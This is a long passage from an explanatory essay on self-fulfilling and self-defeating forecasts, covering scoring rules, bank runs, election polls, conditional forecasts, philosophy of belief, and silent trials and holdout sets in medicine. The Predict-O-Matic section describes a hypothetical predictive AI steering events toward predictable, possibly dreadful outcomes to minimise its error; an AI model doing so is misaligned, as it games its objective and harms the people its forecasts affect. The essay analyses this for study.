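Hardly anyone has measured such a map. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records how people's data change under a range of models. Most experiments take an existing dataset and add people's reactions by formula. Perdomo and colleagues did this with credit data. Their simulated applicants could change features such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score, while their default outcomes stayed fixed. This common design tests whether retraining can cope with people who game a model. But nobody in such an experiment defaults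 because of a forecast, so it gives little evidence about self-fulfilling prophecies.

Some studies use real data for the simpler case in which a prediction affects only the outcome of the person it is about. In one of the survey's examples, a school district predicts which pupils are unlikely to graduate and gives them extra help. This changes only their chance of graduating, not their earlier marks. Researchers could in principle learn how pupils with similar histories respond to different predictions. But if the district has only ever used one model, pupils with the same history have all received the same prediction. Kehrenberg and colleagues call this a lack of coverage. The forecaster has the same difficulty at 50.

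## Choosing between forecasts that would each come true

The market forecaster reached 50 without realising that visitors were reacting to her forecasts. Other forecasters know that people react to what they publish. A central bank expects its inflation forecast to influence wages and prices, and a pollster knows that voters read polls. These forecasters make no process mistake, so they can look for a self-consistent forecast directly instead of drifting towards one. But there might not be one, or there might be several, in which case they have to choose between them.

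### Why a correct public forecast can exist

In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it false. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the debate that followed. The worry was an infinite regress, in which people react to a forecast and falsify it, the forecaster publishes a new one that allows for their reaction, people react to that one too, and so on.

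Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* both showed in 1954 that a published forecast can be correct even when people react to it. For a forecast of a single percentage, a graph is enough to explain the argument. The published forecast runs along the bottom, the resulting outcome runs up the side, and the two are equal on the diagonal. If the forecast is 0%, the outcome can't be lower, so the curve showing the outcome for each forecast starts on or above the diagonal. If the forecast is 100%, the outcome can't be higher, so the curve ends on or below it. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at that point will be correct. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

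The traffic app had no correct forecast because every driver switched roads at exactly 50%. If some drivers are more cautious than others, the chance of a jam might instead fall smoothly from 100% to 0% as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, and a forecast of 50% would then be right.

A correct forecast can exist even though the regress is real. In the version of the market where retraining drove the forecast further and further from 50, a forecast of 50 would have been exactly right, and a forecaster who knew the formula could have found it by solving an equation. When the philosopher Roger Buck raised the regress again in the 1960s, Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood their theorem.

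But the theorem assumes that the reaction to a forecast has no jumps, and Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, claimed only that a correct prediction exists "in most cases" of self-defeat. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a more detailed model of an economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Even when a correct forecast exists, the theorem doesn't show how to find it.

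### Finding one without knowing how people react

Perdomo shows that a forecaster can find calibrated forecasts efficiently, whatever the reaction to them looks like and even if she knows nothing about it. In one method, roughly, she checks before each forecast how far her earlier ones missed, giving more weight to those made in similar circumstances and with similar numbers. She then picks a forecast at which these weighted misses cancel out, or 0% or 100% if there isn't one. Whatever happens next, her overall bias can grow only slowly. After many rounds she can stop learning and pick one of her past forecasting rules at random each time. Collecting four times as much data halves the limit on her remaining bias.

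Randomizing lets a forecaster cope with jumps. In the original traffic example, if an app switches at random between forecasts of 49.9% and 50%, jams will occur on about half of all days, which is about what it forecasts.

This calibration is slightly odd, because a driver who compared the days would notice that a 49.9% forecast is always followed by a jam and a 50% forecast never is. Perdomo's guarantee still holds because it covers only checks that treat nearly identical forecasts alike, but the drivers in this example react to the tiny difference.

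Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts can be almost useless. Suppose an event is one percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less likely if it is higher. No single forecast is correct, but a random mixture of 50% and slightly more than 50% is calibrated in Perdomo's sense. Its average squared error is about 0.25, the same as forecasting 50% for a fair coin toss. If the forecaster says 0%, the event happens 1% of the time and the error is 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer events as well as match them, though "good" here again means only that the error is small.

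### One election with three correct forecasts

The reaction curve can cross the diagonal more than once. Suppose 52% of voters intend to vote for a candidate, and some voters like to back a winner. Each point that a published forecast is above or below 50% raises or lowers her share of the vote by two points, up to ten points either way.

| Published forecast | Her share of the vote |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
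| 42% | 42% |
| 48% | 48% |
| 52% | 56% |
| 62% | 62% |

The pollster correctly finds that the candidate has 52% support, but publishing that figure changes how people vote, so it turns out wrong as a forecast. He could publish 42%, 48% or 62% instead, and any of these would come true exactly. If he publishes 42% or 48%, though, she loses an election she would have won if he had published nothing.

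Simon saw this problem. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, a 2020 post by Nuño Sempere, quotes a passage saying that there is always at least one self-consistent election forecast that leaves the winner unchanged. The passage adds that other forecasts may also come true while causing the defeat of the candidate who would otherwise have won.

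So a pollster can follow a fairly neutral rule of publishing a correct forecast that doesn't change the winner, which in this example is 62%. The rule is harder to apply when there is no clear answer to what would have happened without a forecast. For example, if a central bank that publishes a forecast every quarter suddenly stopped, investors would wonder what it was hiding.

### A bank that an accurate forecaster would ruin

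Merton's depositors ruined a bank because of a rumour. Suppose a respected forecaster publishes her estimate of the chance that a bank will fail this year. If she says 50% or less, most depositors leave their money in the bank, and it has a 20% chance of failing. If she says anything higher, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank has a 98% chance of failing.

She can correctly forecast either a 20% or a 98% chance of failure. If she forecasts 20% for a hundred such banks, about 20 will fail, and if she forecasts 98%, about 98 will. Her forecasts are calibrated either way, but her expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 with the lower forecast and 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02 with the higher one. If she is paid for accuracy, she earns more by forecasting 98%, which causes about 78 more of the hundred banks to fail.

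Even if she is honest and understands her influence, her forecast can produce an extreme outcome. As in the lending example, such outcomes are easier to predict.

### What scoring rules reward

People who pay forecasters for accuracy usually want a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives a forecaster her best expected score if she reports what she believes. A penalty equal to the squared error is one example. The guarantee assumes that her forecast doesn't influence the event. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when it does.

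A forecast is honest if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once she has made it, so an honest forecast is a fixed point. Proper scoring rules often reward a dishonest one. Suppose that 30% is the only correct forecast of some event, and that each percentage point she moves her forecast away from 30% moves the event's probability a quarter of a point in the same direction. If she says 30%, her expected squared error is 0.21. If she says 20%, she knows the forecast is wrong, because the event's probability becomes 27.5%, but her expected squared error falls to 0.205.

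This happens because the penalty for being wrong grows with the square of the error, so a small departure from the correct forecast lowers her score very little. The same departure makes the event more predictable, roughly in proportion to its size. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can favor an incorrect forecast in this way, even when people react weakly and there is only one correct forecast. Under some smoothness conditions, if the reaction is drawn at random, there is zero chance that a forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is both correct and best for the forecaster's score.

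In their example of a bank run, the chance of a run is *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9), where *p* is the forecast, so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be correct. The expected errors below follow from that formula.

| Forecast of a run | Chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

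A forecaster who stuck to correct forecasts would be indifferent between announcing a 10% and a 90% chance of a run, although the two have very different consequences for the bank. If she cares only about her score, she will falsely announce that a run is certain, because that forecast gets the best score.

How wrong the forecaster's best-scoring forecast can be depends on how strongly people react to it. For a yes-or-no event with a squared-error penalty, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound on the error is half the strength of the reaction. If each point of forecast moves the probability by at most a fifth of a point, the best-scoring forecast will be wrong by at most ten percentage points. They also simulated 948 random reactions with five possible outcomes each. The best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities differed by an average of 0.10, measured as a straight-line distance across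 all five outcomes. These were toy problems, so the figure is weak evidence about real forecasters.

For yes-or-no events, a better scoring rule can in theory make the error arbitrarily small, provided there is a known limit on how strongly people react to the forecast. But the stakes then become very uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds and a few cents when it is near a half. They prove that any rule this precise has the same kind of unevenness. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

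Even a rule that kept the forecaster close to honest forecasts would affect which one she chose. Such a rule always favours either the lowest or the highest of the correct probabilities, so in the bank example she would never pick 60%. A designer could make the rule favour the lowest, which would probably be sensible for banks, but would first have to decide that bank runs are bad. The forecaster's pay would then depend on that decision as well as on accuracy.

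In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found that strictly proper scoring rules can fail to deter experts from manipulating events, and constructed a simple class of rules that did deter them within the paper's model.

Another approach is to stop rewarding forecasters for their influence. A forecaster could keep revising her forecast to match the latest outcomes, as in retraining. In the bank example, she would end at 10% if she started below 60% and at 90% if she started above it. Oesterheld and colleagues think an AI system built this way could be safer, because it would not be selecting a fixed point to serve a goal. That seems right, though the bank's fate would then depend on an arbitrary starting number.

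### Forecasts with an "if" in them

A forecaster can sometimes avoid the choice by saying what will happen under each of several conditions. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with Covid-19. Suppose policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. Every unconditional forecast is then wrong, but a forecaster can correctly predict many cases without distancing and few with it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly forecasts temperatures for different levels of emissions.

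This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the stated condition, and nothing else influences both the condition and the outcome. In the bank example, the forecaster might say the bank has a 20% chance of failing if depositors stay and a 98% chance if they run. Both statements can be true whatever the depositors do. She would still influence them by publishing, because some might see the 98% figure and withdraw their money, but she would no longer be telling them whether to expect a run.

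Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can fail even here. Suppose a manager will choose whichever of two projects the forecaster says is more likely to succeed. Project A has a 60% chance and project B a 10% chance. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the manager chooses A and her expected squared error is 0.24. If she lies that A has a 5% chance but still reports 10% for B, the manager chooses B, so her lie about A is never tested and her expected squared error is only 0.09.

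They offer two remedies. One is to tie the forecaster's pay to the decision-maker's interests, so that she gains when the manager's project succeeds. The other is to score her on an unbiased estimate of the gap between her forecast and the probabilities that result from it, so that she gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable. The second remedy addresses the problem directly, but the estimate requires more information than an ordinary score because a single outcome reveals little about a probability.

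### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, posted on LessWrong in October 2019, imagines a machine built only to make accurate forecasts. The forecasts gradually start to shape the world. If the machine predicts that stocks will rise, people buy them, which makes them rise. One character worries that the machine might favour a dreadful future because that future would be "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". The story also points out that people who bet on forecasts can have the opposite incentive, because a trader profits by betting on something unlikely and then making it happen.

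The story is a thought experiment and doesn't show that any real system behaves like this. Oesterheld and colleagues' results support one part of it, since a system that chose its forecasts to maximise an accuracy score would often have a reason to influence events. But the results don't show that training a system to predict well would make it choose forecasts this way.

A machine might arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast without aiming for one. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, a 2019 follow-up by John Maxwell, describes a predictor that knows of another predictor whose forecasts always seem to come true. The first predictor writes a story about the future and revises anything implausible. A story in which the other predictor is wrong looks implausible, so it changes that forecast, then the events that would follow from it, and continues until the forecast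 and events agree. In the comments, Maxwell concedes that this isn't certain to happen, because fixing one part of the story could spoil another. Repeatedly asking the same machine the same question, while telling it how people will respond to its last answer, could have a similar effect.

Maxwell suggests asking the machine what would happen if everyone ignored its forecast. People could ask about particular actions separately. To know whether such answers are accurate, someone would have to withhold some forecasts and score only the withheld ones.

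Most of the real examples Sempere collected are about people. In 2017 an unknown pollster called Delphi Analytica reported that the musician Kid Rock was leading a sitting US senator by 30% to 26%. Nobody could establish that the poll was real. On a prediction market, the price of a bet on the senator fell from 78 cents to 63 before recovering to 70. Kid Rock later said he would take a "hard look" at running. Whoever released the poll may only have wanted to fool journalists, but anyone who knew it was fake could have made money from the fall in price.

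### The climber and the leaper

Some beliefs can make themselves true without anyone publishing them. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* gives "I'm confident" as an example, since believing it can make a person more confident. Philosophers have argued for over a century about whether someone can use evidence to decide which of these beliefs to hold.

William James, in *The Sentiment of Rationality*, described a climber in the Alps whose only escape is a terrible leap. He has never made one like it and has no evidence that he can. Confidence would steady him, but doubt would make him hesitate until he was exhausted, jump in despair and fall. James thought it wise to believe what one desires, because believing it helps make it true. He was answering W. K. Clifford, who held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

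In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), Hilary Greaves gives a more exact version. Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, and his chance of jumping across equals his confidence that he will. If he is 30% confident, he has a 30% chance. Any confidence from 0% to 100% is therefore self-consistent, and Bob knows this.

Evidence arguably can't settle which forecast he should believe, because all of it concerns what will happen *if* he has a certain degree of confidence. It supports "if I am sure I will make it, I will" and "if I am sure I won't, I will fall" equally well. J. David Velleman argued in *Epistemic Freedom* (1989) that people are often in this position about their own actions. A woman deciding whether to go for a walk tends to do what she expects to do, partly because people want their own behaviour to make sense to them. She can affirm that she will go, or that she will stay, without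 risk of being wrong. People follow evidence in order to reach the truth, Velleman argued, and she will reach it whichever she affirms.

One objection is that evidence about Bob may favour one forecast over the other. If he has always become confident at the last moment, a friend watching him should expect him to succeed. Velleman can accept this. The friend has to follow the evidence because her opinion has no effect on the jump, but Bob would be right even if he concluded that he would fail.

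Rae Langton raised a more difficult objection in *Intention as Faith* (2004). On Velleman's account, a person forms a belief before she has adequate evidence for it, and she gets that evidence only because she formed the belief. This looks like a leap of faith even if the belief always turns out to be true. A defender could answer that Bob, unlike an ordinary wishful thinker, already knows he will be right whichever belief he adopts. But James's climber doesn't know this, because he could be completely confident and still fall if the gap is too wide.

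Bob's expected squared error is 0.25 if he is 50% confident and zero if he is certain either way, so he could say that the evidence favours certainty. But it would not favour certainty that he will succeed over certainty that he will die, and there are good reasons not to choose beliefs for their expected accuracy at all. In another of Greaves's cases, Emily can plainly see a child in front of her, and ten other children in a summerhouse respond to what she believes. If she believes her eyes, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will definitely come out. Her expected error about the ten is 2.5 if she believes her eyes, whereas the false belief gives her a total error of 1, all of it about the child in front of her. So to be as accurate as possible overall, she should be certain that the child she can see is not there.

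Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2019), reply that beliefs are supposed to fit the world, not the other way round. They would judge a belief by how well it fits, without crediting it for any accuracy a person causes by adopting it. This deals with Emily's case but doesn't help Bob choose, because every degree of confidence he could have fits the world it produces.

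It seems that Bob's evidence leaves the question open, and that he should be confident because he wants to live. There is nothing wrong with relying on a practical reason like this when the evidence doesn't settle what to believe. But evidence leaves such questions open less often than James's example suggests. Suppose confidence helped Bob only somewhat, so that his chance of success was 40% plus 0.4 times his confidence. Then 67% would be the only self-consistent belief, and the evidence would favour it. Complete certainty would raise his chance to 80%, so he might still want to be certain, but he would have to believe something false.

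### Judging a forecast by its effects

The forecaster in the bank example is in Bob's position, except that her choice mainly affects other people. Her evidence supports 20% and 98% equally well, and a score that counts only accuracy gives her a bad reason to prefer 98%. Several philosophers and researchers have therefore proposed other standards.

Philippe van Basshuysen's *Austinian model evaluation* is named after J. L. Austin, a philosopher who studied utterances such as promises. A promise can go wrong, for example because the speaker is insincere, but it isn't true or false. Austin called successful ones "felicitous". Van Basshuysen argues that people use some models to change what the models describe, and that this can be a legitimate purpose. People can then judge such a model partly by whether using it achieved that purpose. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen likewise want people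 to judge self-fulfilling predictive systems by more than accuracy.

An Ebola forecast from the summer of 2014, which Sempere discusses, shows why this is attractive. It projected as many as 1.4 million cases by early 2015 if nobody intervened further. The actual number was far lower, but people later described the forecast as a "call to arms" that helped bring about an international response. Because the forecast was conditional, the low number didn't refute it, although anyone who judged it only by the number of cases would call it terrible. Part of its value may have come from being a reasonable estimate of what would happen without more help.

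De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, go further and argue that a model used in government should be judged by its effects in the world, compared with what the organisation was already doing. Some police departments, for example, score their officers' risk of serious incidents so that supervisors can step in early. If this works, fewer of the predicted incidents occur, but the model has succeeded by changing behaviour. They also argue that choosing which effects to aim for is a political question, which the people with a stake in the outcome should decide rather than technicians.

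That addition matters because "the desired effects" could otherwise mean whatever the model's owner desires. A lender might welcome a credit score that frightens poor applicants away. Even when everyone agrees on the goal, a comforting falsehood can count as a good forecast if good effects are all that matter. King and Mertens ask, more modestly, that assessments consider the consequences of using a prediction and the way people use it, as well as its truth.

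### Whether this is still forecasting

A forecaster who chooses a number for its consequences might seem to have stopped forecasting, and King and Mertens see this as the limit on deliberate self-fulfilling prophecies. A devious police captain could order extra patrols to make a crime forecast come true while everyone else took the figures at face value, but if everyone knew what the captain was doing, they would all be planning rather than predicting.

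This fits a general who "predicts" that his army will march at dawn better than it fits the bank. Suppose the forecaster tells everyone that both 20% and 98% would be correct and that she is publishing 20% because it saves more banks. The depositors can all understand this and still have good reason to stay, since each expects the others to stay, so 20% remains correct without anyone being fooled.

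She made a decision when she chose the lower forecast over the higher one, and King and Mertens are right that this wasn't prediction. But she couldn't decide whether the bank's chance of failing would be 20% or 5%. That depended on its loans and managers, so she had to predict it correctly. If she had said 5% to be more reassuring, the bank would still have had a 20% chance of failing.

Depositors need to know that she respects this limit. Some banks are insolvent and will almost certainly fail whatever she says. If she publishes 20% for those too, because she dislikes bank runs, depositors can't use her forecasts to tell which banks are safe. They will eventually notice, and may then all withdraw their money even when she forecasts 20%. A forecaster who chooses by consequences therefore has to choose only among forecasts that would be correct, and it would help if she said openly when there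 was more than one.

She also has to know both numbers before she can choose between them. If she always publishes 20%, she will, like the market forecaster at 50, get no evidence about the 98%, which is her only reason for thinking the higher forecast would do harm.

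## Ways to recover the missing feedback

The forecaster who always publishes 20% could test her belief about the 98% by publishing the higher number, but that would probably ruin a bank. Most people can test their predictions with less harm. To find out whether a prediction was well founded, they too have to see what happens when nobody acts on it, or estimate what would have happened if nobody had.

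They may not need many such cases. Suppose a lender marks 1,000 borrowers as bad risks, then picks 100 of them at random to pay the ordinary interest rate and charges the other 900 a high rate. Of those paying the high rate, 65% default, compared with 30% of those paying the ordinary rate. So about 30% of all the flagged borrowers would have defaulted at the ordinary rate, and the high rate caused about half of the rest to default, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. In the earlier notation, *p* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.5. With only 100 borrowers paying the ordinary rate, the estimate is rough, and the true *p* could be anywhere from about 21% to 40%. But the lender could not have estimated *p* even from a million borrowers if they had all paid the high rate.

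### Predictions that nobody sees

The least intrusive method is shadow deployment, often called a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions that doctors can't see. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. The model's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two sets of silent-trial data.

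Hiding forecasts from staff during a test matters more when staff could easily make them come true. If staff expect a child to stay ten days, they may plan the last tests and the discharge for day ten. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent test of such forecasts at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. From January to June 2024, a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions, and the hospital stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them. This design measures accuracy under ordinary care, but it can't show whether sharing the forecasts with staff would change how long children stay.

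Silent trials also delay any benefit from a good model, and they put researchers in an awkward position if a hidden score suggests that a child is in danger. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites earlier work that found inconsistent terms and reporting in silent trials and no formal guidance on how to run them.

Blinding hides the prediction from some people but not others. A school could hide Anna's test result from her teacher, or tell the teacher but have a stranger mark the exam. Suppose researchers randomly divide pupils with high predicted marks into three groups. In the first, the teachers know the prediction and mark the exams themselves, and 80% of pupils get high marks. In the second, the teachers know the prediction but strangers who don't know it mark the exams, and 70% get high marks. In the third, neither teachers nor markers know the prediction, and 60% get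 high marks. Lenient marking then accounts for ten percentage points and different teaching for another ten, so only the 60% is evidence of how well the test predicts marks.

Blinding depends on people not guessing what researchers have hidden from them. It can also make care worse when the hidden information would have helped, as an EEG can after cardiac arrest.

### Withholding predictions at random

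Once people are using a prediction, someone can withhold it in randomly chosen cases. If the newsletter skipped its forecast one week, attendance at the market might fall from 5,000 to 1,000. Rain that week could also lower attendance, so the forecaster should skip several randomly chosen weeks. Visitors who remember the previous week's forecast might still come, and she would then underestimate her influence.

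*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) works out this method for a score that estimates a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors use the score to help decide who should take it. If researchers later refit the score to everyone's outcomes, high-risk women will look safer than they would be without treatment, because aspirin protected some of them. Doctors using the new score could then fail to give aspirin to similar women.

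Retraining could settle on a score that is correct but misleading. In another of their examples, a person has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat in proportion to the score. A score of 30% could lead to a mild treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. The forecast is then correct, but to decide how much to treat, the doctors needed to know the 50% risk without treatment.

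To avoid this, researchers can keep a holdout set, a randomly chosen group of women who get ordinary care without a score. They build the next version of the score using only these women's outcomes. If they also calculate the current score for this group without showing it to anyone, they can check its accuracy and compare the group's outcomes with those of women whose doctors saw the score.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that it isn't enough to study only the high-scoring women who didn't get aspirin. Suppose that 20% of 1,000 high-scoring women would develop pre-eclampsia without aspirin. Doctors give aspirin to 800 and leave out 200 who seem healthier in ways the score doesn't include. If 10% of those 200 develop pre-eclampsia, researchers who rely on them will estimate the untreated risk for all high-scoring women at 10%, half its true level.

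A holdout set should be large enough to produce a good score but no larger, because the women in it go without one. In the table, which uses invented numbers, 5% of women become ill without a score, the best possible score would reduce this to 3%, and a score built from *n* women adds 4/*n* to that 3%. The 10,000 women include the holdout set and everyone who later benefits from the score built on it.

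| Women in the holdout set | Cases among them | Cases among the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 490 | 500 |
| 500 | 25 | 361 | 386 |
| 1,400 | 70 | 283 | 353 |
| 5,000 | 250 | 154 | 404 |

With only 200 women held out, the score is so poor that it is no more useful than having no score. The best number to hold out here is about 1,400. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, a best size exists between holding out nobody and everyone.

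They also show that, with holdouts, avoidable harm can grow more slowly than the population. If the population is eight times as large, researchers can double the holdout set and update the score twice as often, and the avoidable harm grows only about fourfold. If they never update the score, or retrain it on people whose care it influenced, the harm grows at least eightfold. These results concern very large populations and assume that people's risks keep drifting over time. If the risks stayed the same, there would be little reason to update a good score.

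### Trials of access to a model

A holdout works less well if doctors learn what tends to produce a high score and apply that knowledge to patients who weren't scored. Researchers can reduce this problem with a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns each doctor, ward or hospital to use the model or not. Suppose ten cancer centres get the radiotherapy model and ten similar ones don't. With the earlier numbers, 35% of patients would survive at the centres with the model and 45% at the others, so comparing survival rates would clearly reveal the harm that the AUC did not show.

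Such a trial measures the combined effect of the model and how people use it. If it finds no difference, the model may be poor, doctors may have ignored it, or they may have followed it and given a treatment that doesn't work. Researchers therefore need to record what doctors did as well as what happened to patients.

Cluster trials also need more patients, because people in the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. With 40 wards of 50 patients each, and a correlation of only 0.05 between patients in the same ward, 2,000 patients provide about as much information as 580 independently randomised ones. The need for so many patients may be one reason why direct evidence is scarce. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* cites a review of medical AI devices that the FDA approved from 2015 to 2020. Most studies took place before deployment, and hardly anyone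 had evaluated the devices afterwards.

### Measuring something the prediction can't touch

If a prediction changes only the record of an outcome and not the outcome itself, a separate record can reveal the mistake without anyone withholding anything. Captain Deployment, for example, could have compared her figures with a survey asking residents about burglaries.

One street is usually too small for a victim survey. If burglars break into 4% of homes a year, a survey of 200 households will find about eight burglaries on average, but chance could easily make it four or twelve. Researchers would have to pool thousands of households on flagged streets and compare them with thousands elsewhere. Surveys also miss offences without a victim to interview, such as drug possession. For those, researchers need something like the public health data Lum and Isaac used in Oakland. And if patrols deter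 burglars, the survey will count only the burglaries that remain. To estimate how many there would have been without the patrols, researchers would also need the police to vary their patrols at random.

Another approach is to test the reasoning behind the prediction. According to the rumour, Merton's bank was insolvent, and an auditor could have checked its books before the queue made this true. Similarly, autopsies of patients who died after cardiac arrest can show whether they had the brain damage that a nerve test indicated. These checks don't rely on the outcome, which the prediction may have influenced, but they test only one step of the argument. Confirming that the bank was insolvent would not have shown that it was bound to fail, because somebody could still have rescued it.

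People can also block the route by which a prediction acts. If someone had suspected that the typhoid physician's fingers were spreading the disease, he could have put on a clean glove for each patient. He would have made the same forecasts, but his patients would mostly have stayed well, and he would have found out within weeks that he couldn't detect typhoid.

### Estimating what nobody saw

When nobody can run an experiment, researchers may be able to use existing records to compare flagged people who got an intervention with flagged people who didn't, adjusting for recorded differences such as age and severity. This works only if the records include everything important that influenced both the decision to intervene and the outcome. The example of the 200 women without aspirin shows how the comparison can fail when the records leave something out.

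Researchers can also build a model that predicts the outcome under a given treatment. The cancer centre's model gave a 30% chance of survival for fast-growing tumours, but the doctors needed to know that the chance was 30% with radiotherapy and 10% without it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends that intensive care models account for the effects of treatment in this way. The hard part is getting data that separate those effects from doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment.

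In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij offer a way to estimate a system's effect before anyone uses it. They define this deployment effect as the average outcome with the system minus the average outcome without it. They prove that data from only one of those situations can't determine the effect if the data contain just people's features and outcomes. But researchers may be able to work it out if they also know what people would do in the other situation.

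The radiotherapy example shows how this works:

1. The centre has been giving radiotherapy to a random half of its patients with fast-growing tumours. Its records show that 30% survive with treatment and 10% without, so 20% survive overall.
2. Researchers show the model's predictions to some doctors and ask what they would prescribe. Other doctors, who haven't seen the predictions, choose the treatment that patients actually get.
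3. The doctors who saw the predictions say they would treat none of these patients. Survival would therefore be 10%, and using the model would cost ten lives in every hundred.

The researchers learn this without any patient losing treatment because of the model. If a hospital already uses a prediction system, the researchers can instead ask doctors for their treatment plans before showing them the prediction.

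Boeken and colleagues tested the method on simulated data. About half of cases had a bad outcome without a warning system, but only about 3% did once a system's warnings led people to act. Before deployment, the method correctly estimated this drop of about 47 percentage points. Retraining the system on the outcomes its warnings had improved would have made it underestimate the danger, and the method estimated that this would undo the whole improvement.

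The prediction must affect the outcome only through the recorded action. Researchers can't test this beforehand, because they have no outcomes yet from people using the system. This assumption is fairly plausible for a drug that doctors either prescribe or don't, but much less so for Anna's teacher, who might act on her expectations through many small differences in attention that nobody records. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues are sceptical for this reason. Decisions in medicine, finance and law are often so nuanced that even good records won't show how much a score influenced them. Doctors' stated plans may also differ from what they would do.

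*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) considers cases where researchers have kept a record of past predictions. The researchers can then train a second model to predict outcomes from people's features and the predictions made about them, which should show how the outcome would change with a different prediction. But most models always give the same prediction to people with the same features, which is the lack of coverage that Kehrenberg and colleagues described.

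Adding a little randomness to the predictions solves this problem, and dividing scores into bands can too. Borrowers just above and just below a boundary are nearly identical, but a bank may charge them different interest rates. If the default rate jumps at the boundary, the different treatment is probably the reason, although this is direct evidence only about borderline borrowers. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also show that a model can help if it is more complicated than the real relationship between features and outcomes, because its predictions then vary in ways that the features alone wouldn't explain. All these methods require organisations to store their predictions, which is easy if they start early but may be impossible later.

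*AI as an intervention* recommends making good use of existing data before running an expensive randomised trial, including by estimating what would have happened if people had acted differently. That is sensible, but these estimates fail when everyone with the same prediction gets the same treatment. If the cancer centre had treated everybody, its records would contain no untreated patients with fast-growing tumours, so the 10% figure could not have been calculated from them. A statistical program might still produce a number by extending a pattern from other patients, but that number would rest on an assumption rather than on observed outcomes. Adjusting medical records also cannot reveal wrong diagnoses of brain death. Doctors almost always withdraw life support after this diagnosis, so, as Mertens and colleagues point out, they almost never have an opportunity to discover that it was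 wrong.

### Why decision-makers may have to choose badly on purpose

Missing outcomes also make it difficult to reward forecasters for honesty. For example, a forecaster might believe project A has a 60% chance of success but report 5%. If the manager then chooses project B, with its 10% chance, and never tries A, there is no outcome to check her forecast against.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, studies this problem in decision markets, where people bet on the outcome of each possible action before a decision-maker picks one. According to the summary of their theorem in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), such a market strictly rewards honesty only if the decision is random and every action has some chance of being taken.

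Choosing at random alone isn't enough. If the manager picks the project with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other project 10% of the time, the forecaster still gains by lying unless her penalty is larger when the manager makes the unlikely choice. The table shows her expected penalty, based on squared error.

| How the manager chooses and scores | If she is honest | If she lies about A |
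|---|---|---|
| Always picks the better forecast | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Picks it 90% of the time | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Same, but divides the penalty by the chance of that choice | 0.33 | 0.63 |

In the last row, an honest forecaster expects the same penalty as if the manager had tried both projects and scored each forecast separately. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a market with this property.

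To get honest forecasts, the manager must sometimes pick a project that will probably fail, which here lowers the overall chance of success from 60% to 55%. He could pick the worse project only 1% of the time and lose half a percentage point, but he would then have to multiply the forecaster's penalty by 100 on those occasions. He also has to go through with the bad choice whenever it comes up, or the forecaster has no reason to fear it.

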